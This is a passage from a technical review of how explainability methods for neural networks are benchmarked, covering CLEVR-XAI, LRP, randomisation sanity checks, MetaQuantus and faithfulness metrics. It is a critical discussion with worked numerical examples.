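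Arras and colleagues tested this with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. When they tuned and scored the methods on these questions alone, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.87 and that of integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.70. They conclude that the network mainly uses the target object for every type of question. The argument is partly circular, because they infer which parts of the image the network used from the heatmaps being tested. If a method highlighted the target for some other reason, its scores would also change little.

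CLEVR-XAI acknowledges that its masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise a shape. An explanation that correctly highlighted a shadow would lose points. The images include shadows anyway to keep them realistic.

A more direct test would use the scene generator to render a scene again without its shadows, or without one of the other objects, and see whether the network's answer changes. Removing an object this way usually leaves an ordinary CLEVR image, without the holes that make pixel-flipping hard to interpret.

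### Tuning, and a winner from the same group

Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored best on the same simple questions for which they report results. They acknowledge that ordinary users can't do this because they have no masks to tune against. The settings matter a good deal. With the noise level and number of samples that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend, its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower and not much better than the plain gradient's.

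LRP's settings matter even more. The winning version used a rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(z_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (z_k w_{kj})^+ + (b_j)^+}\, R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, $b_j$ is a constant that neuron $j$ adds, and $^+$ means that negative values become zero. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 3 receives contributions of 4 and −1 from its two inputs, and its constant is zero. The basic LRP rule gives the inputs relevances of 4 and −1, while this rule gives them 3 and 0. The basic rule performed very poorly when Arras and colleagues used it in every layer. The benchmark therefore supports one version of LRP, and other versions may not explain a network as well.

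Although Samek helped to invent LRP, Arras and colleagues tuned all methods by the same procedure, and LRP won without having the most settings to choose from. SmoothGrad had up to 80 combinations of four variants, five noise levels and four sample counts. Arras and colleagues then used the chosen settings on the complex questions without further tuning, and LRP still led, although these questions were about the same images.

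The benchmark's setup may also favor LRP in a way that is harder to rule out. The group chose a task and a network made of simple, standard layers, partly so that the network's complexity would not obscure the comparison. If LRP suits such networks particularly well, rerunning the benchmark would give the same result without revealing the bias, so tests on other data and models are more informative.

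### Do later benchmarks agree?

Later benchmarks support parts of the ranking, but they do not consistently place LRP first or Grad-CAM last. *Assessing fidelity in xai post-hoc techniques* (2024), which compares methods on three artificial image datasets, gives the strongest support. Its results broadly match those on CLEVR-XAI: methods that use the gradient or pass the output back through the network were more accurate than both the Grad-CAM family and methods that alter the input.

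Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, got quite different results on about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict measurements such as the volume of one brain structure, after adjusting each measurement so that only that structure carried information about it. To check that the networks relied on the structure, they removed it from the scans, and accuracy dropped to almost nothing. This is better evidence of what the networks used than Arras and colleagues have for theirs.

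Under several versions of its rules, LRP often highlighted regions unrelated to the task, and Grad-CAM often failed to find the right region. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. Siegel and colleagues then ran the same implementations on ImageNet photographs and scored them with relevance mass accuracy, the metric from CLEVR-XAI. On the photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues suggest that LRP and Grad-CAM suit pictures of distinct objects with sharp edges, such as CLEVR scenes, but fail on the faint, spread-out patterns in brain scans.

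The results on their photographs support LRP's high rank but contradict Grad-CAM's low one. Cedro and Chlebus did not test LRP, but some of their results also contradict Grad-CAM's low rank. They used rank accuracy to score five methods on 11 image classifiers. On photographs of cats and dogs, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.46 and integrated gradients 0.36. A random ranking of pixels would score about 0.30. On CLEVR-XAI, integrated gradients had scored three times as high as Grad-CAM.

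Cedro and Chlebus mainly tested whether larger models have better explanations. The largest model in a family scored best in only 11 of 90 comparisons. They also tested chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the classifiers did reasonably well but every method's rank accuracy was near zero. We can't tell from the masks whether the heatmaps or the classifiers were at fault, and Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that a mask may leave out cues that matter to a diagnosis.

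### Answer keys taken from the model

FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) derives its known answers from the model's behaviour. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it, the images show artificial birds of 50 classes, each defined by a combination of parts such as beak, wings and tail. To measure how much a part matters, the tester removes it, fills in the background behind it and records how far the model's score falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the test images resemble ones the model was trained on.

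This avoids guessing what the model looked at, but it has the same weakness as pixel-flipping. If either of two parts is enough to identify a bird, both count as unimportant in the answer key.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to time series, tables and silhouettes of the birds, also without testing LRP. On the silhouettes, they measured how closely each explanation matched the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. The gradient and integrated gradients were among the best of six methods but reached only 0.38. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, came last with 0.29. On a second metric, which measures how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant places, LIME came first with 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50, the level of chance.

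On tabular data, the gradient scored 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.64. The known answers for tabular data nearly guarantee this result, because they define a feature's importance as the change in the output when the feature drops by a hundredth of its range, which is almost exactly what the gradient measures. Integrated gradients scores poorly because it instead measures the effect of moving the input all the way from a baseline value to its actual value.

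*XAI-TRIS* (2024) uses one linear and three non-linear image tasks in which the features that distinguish the classes are known by design. Explanation methods often gave high relevance to features with no statistical relationship to the label. Such features can still help a model predict the label, so giving them high relevance is not necessarily an error. For example, if the label depends on how light a painted patch is and the lighting in the room varies, a good model might subtract the brightness of the wall from that of the patch. A faithful heatmap would then have to include the wall, even though the wall alone is unrelated to the label. The lighting in CLEVR scenes varies too, so a network could in principle use the grey plane in the same way, even to judge an object's colour.

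Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) dismiss many earlier answer keys as "guessed" in *BEAM*, which they presented at a conference in August 2026. They construct image classifiers instead of training them, so they know exactly what each pixel contributes. Several widely used methods highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some instances contributed to the output. CLEVR-XAI's single-object questions test for much the same fault, but with BEAM's classifiers the researchers know for certain what the model used. It is still unclear whether methods that fail on a constructed network also fail on a trained one.

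## Testing the metrics themselves

Different tests can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation method. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues and Grad-CAM passed it, but on CLEVR-XAI guided backpropagation scored far higher than Grad-CAM. The CLEVR-XAI results of Arras and colleagues also conflict with those of ROAR, the test that retrains networks on altered images:

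| Method | Randomisation test | ROAR | Mass accuracy on CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | No better than random | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | No better than random | 0.58 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed | – | 0.58 |
| Gradient | Passed | No better than random | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | – | 0.09 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, pixel by pixel. To decide which metrics' results to believe, researchers have to test the metrics themselves, which they call meta-evaluation.

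### What the randomisation test can show

In the randomisation test, the tester replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the top down. After each layer, the tester computes a new heatmap for the same image and class and compares it with the original, using a rank correlation or a measure of visual similarity. In a second test, the tester retrains the network on randomly shuffled labels and checks whether the heatmaps change.

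Passing is weak evidence, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still be a poor explanation. Grad-CAM's two results are compatible because its heatmaps change with the weights but are too coarse to isolate a small object. When Arras and colleagues kept only target objects of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the gradient's.

Guided backpropagation is harder to explain. If its heatmaps hardly depend on the weights, they should resemble the output of an edge detector and mark every object in the scene. But 72% of its relevance fell on objects and 58% on the target object alone, so the target received about four fifths of the relevance on objects. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test is at fault. They argue that it is too far removed from the prediction task, and that altering a network, which CLEVR-XAI does not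 do, may produce artefacts.

The design of the CLEVR-XAI network suggests another explanation. The question enters the network partway through and affects which units are active above that point. A method that passes relevance back through the active units could therefore highlight the right object even if its heatmap didn't depend on the network's answer. An ordinary image classifier has no question input, and the choice of class enters only at the top. Guided backpropagation may be good at showing which object a network used but bad at showing why it gave one answer rather than another. Randomising only the layers above the question's entry point, then scoring the heatmaps again, would test this.

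Sixt and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in several methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP. As these methods pass relevance down through a network, it can settle into the same pattern wherever it started, so the explanation no longer depends on the top layers. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second passes 30% to the first and 70% to the second. After ten such layers, the first neuron has 60% of the relevance, whichever neuron it all started on. This can happen when every contribution is positive, as in the LRP rule that scored best on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues reply that they saw no harm from this in their 12-layer network, but that it might matter in a much deeper one.

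### Critics and repairs

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that the randomisation test rewards noise. A method that drew a new random heatmap every time would pass easily, because its heatmaps would never resemble each other.

They also argue that even a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. When the tester randomises the top layers, the layers below keep their trained weights, so strongly active channels stay strongly active. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 and another has 1, and both get new weights from the same bell curve. The first will still contribute more to the next neuron about 94% of the time, so a heatmap that still highlights the first channel is correct about the partly random network.

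These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps stayed practically the same even when the whole network was random. Such a heatmap may correctly show which parts of an image activate almost any network, but it is weak evidence of what a particular network learned in training. Five of the six critics also helped invent LRP, so they have a stake in the dispute.

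Hedström, Weber, Lapuschkin and Höhne proposed two fixes in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), and Quantus includes both. One averages heatmaps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the influence of random speckle. The other replaces the comparison with a check of whether the heatmap becomes more complex when the whole network is randomised at once, on the theory that an explanation of a network that has learned nothing should be more disordered. Both make the test more reliable, but passing it still shows only that an explanation depends on the network's weights.

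### MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a companion to Quantus, to test metrics of any category. It checks whether a metric's scores stay nearly the same after a small change that doesn't affect the network's prediction, and whether they change after a disruptive one that does. One test makes these changes by adding noise to the input, and the other by multiplying the network's weights by random factors. For example, small input noise might lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and disruptive noise between 0 and 1.

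Each test gives four scores between 0 and 1. Two of the scores use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives a high p-value if a metric's scores did not shift consistently across images.

- **Stable scores:** the average p-value after small changes.
- **Stable ranking:** how often an explanation method keeps its rank after small changes.
- **Changed scores:** one minus the average p-value after disruptive changes.
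- **Worse scores:** how often an explanation scores worse after a disruptive change than before it.

The average of the four is the metric's overall score. For pixel-flipping on ImageNet, one of the two tests gave (0.515 + 0.719 + 1.000 + 0.863)/4 = 0.774. The table compares this with two other metrics on the same test, and with the scores to expect from a metric that returned random numbers:

| Score | Pixel-flipping | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity | Random numbers |
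|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable scores | 0.515 | 0.497 | 0.454 | 0.50 |
| Stable ranking | 0.719 | 0.329 | 0.921 | 0.33 |
| Changed scores | 1.000 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| Worse scores | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.490 | 0.600 | 0.46 |

The last column follows from the definitions. P-values average 0.5 when nothing but chance separates two sets of scores, and a method keeps its rank among three by luck a third of the time. (Hedström and colleagues compared three explanation methods on ImageNet.)

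Over both tests, pixel-flipping averaged 0.698. Faithfulness correlation averaged 0.480, barely above the 0.46 for random numbers. Its low score fits the later comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, where faithfulness correlation differed little across 13 explanation methods. Hedström and colleagues point to how sensitive faithfulness metrics are to their settings.

An average can also hide a serious fault. Max-sensitivity averaged 0.610 over both tests, and its category, robustness, was among the best overall. But on the test in the table, its scores changed consistently, which gave it a perfect 1.000 for reacting, yet it correctly rated the disrupted explanation as worse in only 2.3% of cases.

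Localisation metrics reacted weakly to disrupted inputs. On one test, the Pointing Game gave the disrupted explanation a worse score in only 2.6% of cases. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large masks, and the metrics reacted more on a dataset with smaller ones. A heatmap of pure noise would have a mass accuracy of about 0.60 if the mask covered 60% of the image, but about 0.03 in CLEVR-XAI, where the average target covers 2.6% of the image.

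The stable-scores measure is flawed because even a good metric usually gets about 0.5, the average p-value when scores jitter without drifting. The Wilcoxon test can also give a low p-value when scores shift consistently, even if the shift is tiny. The entropy metric for complexity always ranked the methods the same after small changes, yet it got only 0.170 and 0.221 for stable scores.

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric need not measure what it is supposed to. A metric could ignore the explanation and return the network's confidence in its original answer. It would barely move after small changes, fall after disruptive ones and always rank the explanation methods as equal. Its average would be about 0.875, higher than any of the ten real metrics got on either ImageNet test.

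### How far faithfulness metrics agree

If several metrics measure the same quality, they should rank explanation methods similarly. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) checked this with models that read documents such as forms and receipts. It ran 13 explanation methods on four models and eight datasets, and correlated the rankings from different metrics.

Five faithfulness metrics agreed strongly with one another, including faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate, and the area over the perturbation curve, which is related to pixel-flipping. A sixth, sensitivity-n, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other faithfulness metrics. Monotonicity and infidelity agreed with none. Monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the model's output changes steadily in one direction as features are altered in order of relevance, and 0 otherwise. Even a slight reversal produces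 a 0, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity gave almost every method the same score.

Faithfulness correlation performed surprisingly well given its results on MetaQuantus, but the settings may explain the difference. Saifullah and colleagues grouped the features into words and image patches and replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of them at a time, whereas Nishankar and colleagues replaced less than half a percent of the pixels. Larger changes move the model's output more, which gives the metric more variation to correlate.

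Agreement can also come from a shared bias. All five metrics replace features, and they used the same groups and baseline values, as did the explanation methods that need them. Occlusion, which came out as the most faithful method overall, works much as the metrics do. It slides a window over the input, replaces the window's contents with the baseline value and records how the output changes. Any advantage an explanation gains from sharing its baseline value with the test would therefore appear in all five metrics.

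### Is there one faithfulness to measure?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that much of the remaining disagreement between metrics arises because explanations are ambiguous. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a heatmap or a list of important features leaves unclear exactly what is being claimed about the model. Another view is that the metrics are imperfect measures of the same quantity, in which case the remedy is to find the most accurate one.

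Two common metrics show the difference. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the selected features are removed, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the selected features remain, and a smaller fall is better. Suppose a classifier adds 0.8 to the score for "horse" if a photograph contains a copyright tag or a hurdle, or both, and 0.1 if it contains a mane. A photograph with all three scores 0.9:

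| Selected feature | Fall when removed | Fall when only it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mane | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The mane scores better on comprehensiveness and the tag scores better on sufficiency, and neither result is a measurement error. The mane is the better answer if selecting a feature means that the score depends on it, while the tag is better if selecting a feature means that it is enough for a high score.

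Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness metrics in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that the intended use of an explanation has to justify these choices.

Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to give their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. The official guidance on these notices gives some help in choosing the reference, since one of its examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Such a reference also helps the notice show applicants where they fell short. The researchers'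 own illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile of every factor.

The purpose gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But fixing either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

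Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone can also fail. If either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would treat both as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule lenders should use.

Measurement error remains a problem despite their argument. In MetaQuantus, faithfulness correlation ranked methods no better than chance after tiny changes, and no intended use would justify that. Some choices, such as the baseline value, can either reflect the intended use or introduce error. The argument also covers only metrics that alter the input, so it does not resolve the dispute over the randomisation test.

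### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

A raw score also doesn't show whether an explanation is good for the image in question. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes subtracting the inverse explanation's score from the raw score. The inverse explanation reassigns the same relevance values so that the most relevant feature gets the lowest value, the second most relevant gets the second lowest, and so on. For example, relevances of (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) become (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1).

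Suppose the heatmaps of two photographs both have an area of 0.40 under the pixel-flipping curve, where lower is better. If flipping the pixels in reverse order raises the first heatmap's area to 0.80, the order matters a lot and the heatmap got it largely right. If the second heatmap's area rises only to 0.42, the network's confidence falls about as fast whichever pixels are flipped first, so the 0.40 doesn't show that the heatmap ranked the pixels well.

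The usual alternative is to compare an explanation with a random one, but a single random explanation may be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested both approaches on a dataset with ten features, where they could score all 3,628,800 possible orderings of the features. Subtracting the score of the inverse explanation kept 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as their raw scores. Random comparisons needed more than six samples to do as well, and each sample requires another run of the metric.

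The benefit varies with the metric. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, pixel-flipping's MetaQuantus average was 0.801 with the inverse and 0.579 with a random explanation. Relevance rank accuracy stayed at about 0.60 either way, and faithfulness correlation gained almost nothing in a separate test on ImageNet. The method can't help with sparseness or entropy, because these depend only on the values, not on which pixels have them, so an explanation and its inverse always score the same. It also doesn't correct a badly chosen baseline value, since both explanations are scored with the same one.

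### Choosing the settings that win

Researchers can also favour a method, deliberately or not, through the settings they choose. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström showed this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) by treating the choice of settings as an attack on the evaluation and looking for innocent-looking changes that would alter the outcome. Such changes had large effects across several datasets, models and explanation methods. Because there is no correct answer to check against, a reader can't easily tell whether a setting is sensible or just favours a method.

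Their remedy is to rank the methods under many settings and combine the ranks. The earlier comparison by Møller and colleagues shows how this works. RISE beat integrated gradients under three of their four baseline settings and lost under the fourth, so someone who favoured integrated gradients could report only the fourth. RISE has an average rank of 2.25 over all four settings, and integrated gradients has 2.75.

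Averaging results across settings makes it harder for a method to rank first because of one favorable setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. It also gives every setting equal weight, although in Shanklin and colleagues' view some suit the intended use better than others. A lender with good reason to use a borderline applicant as the reference should not average the results for that applicant with those for an ideal one.

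*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on relevance scores, so that readers can see assumptions such as the baseline value. Committing to the settings before seeing any scores would do more than a checklist to prevent researchers from trying twenty settings and reporting one.
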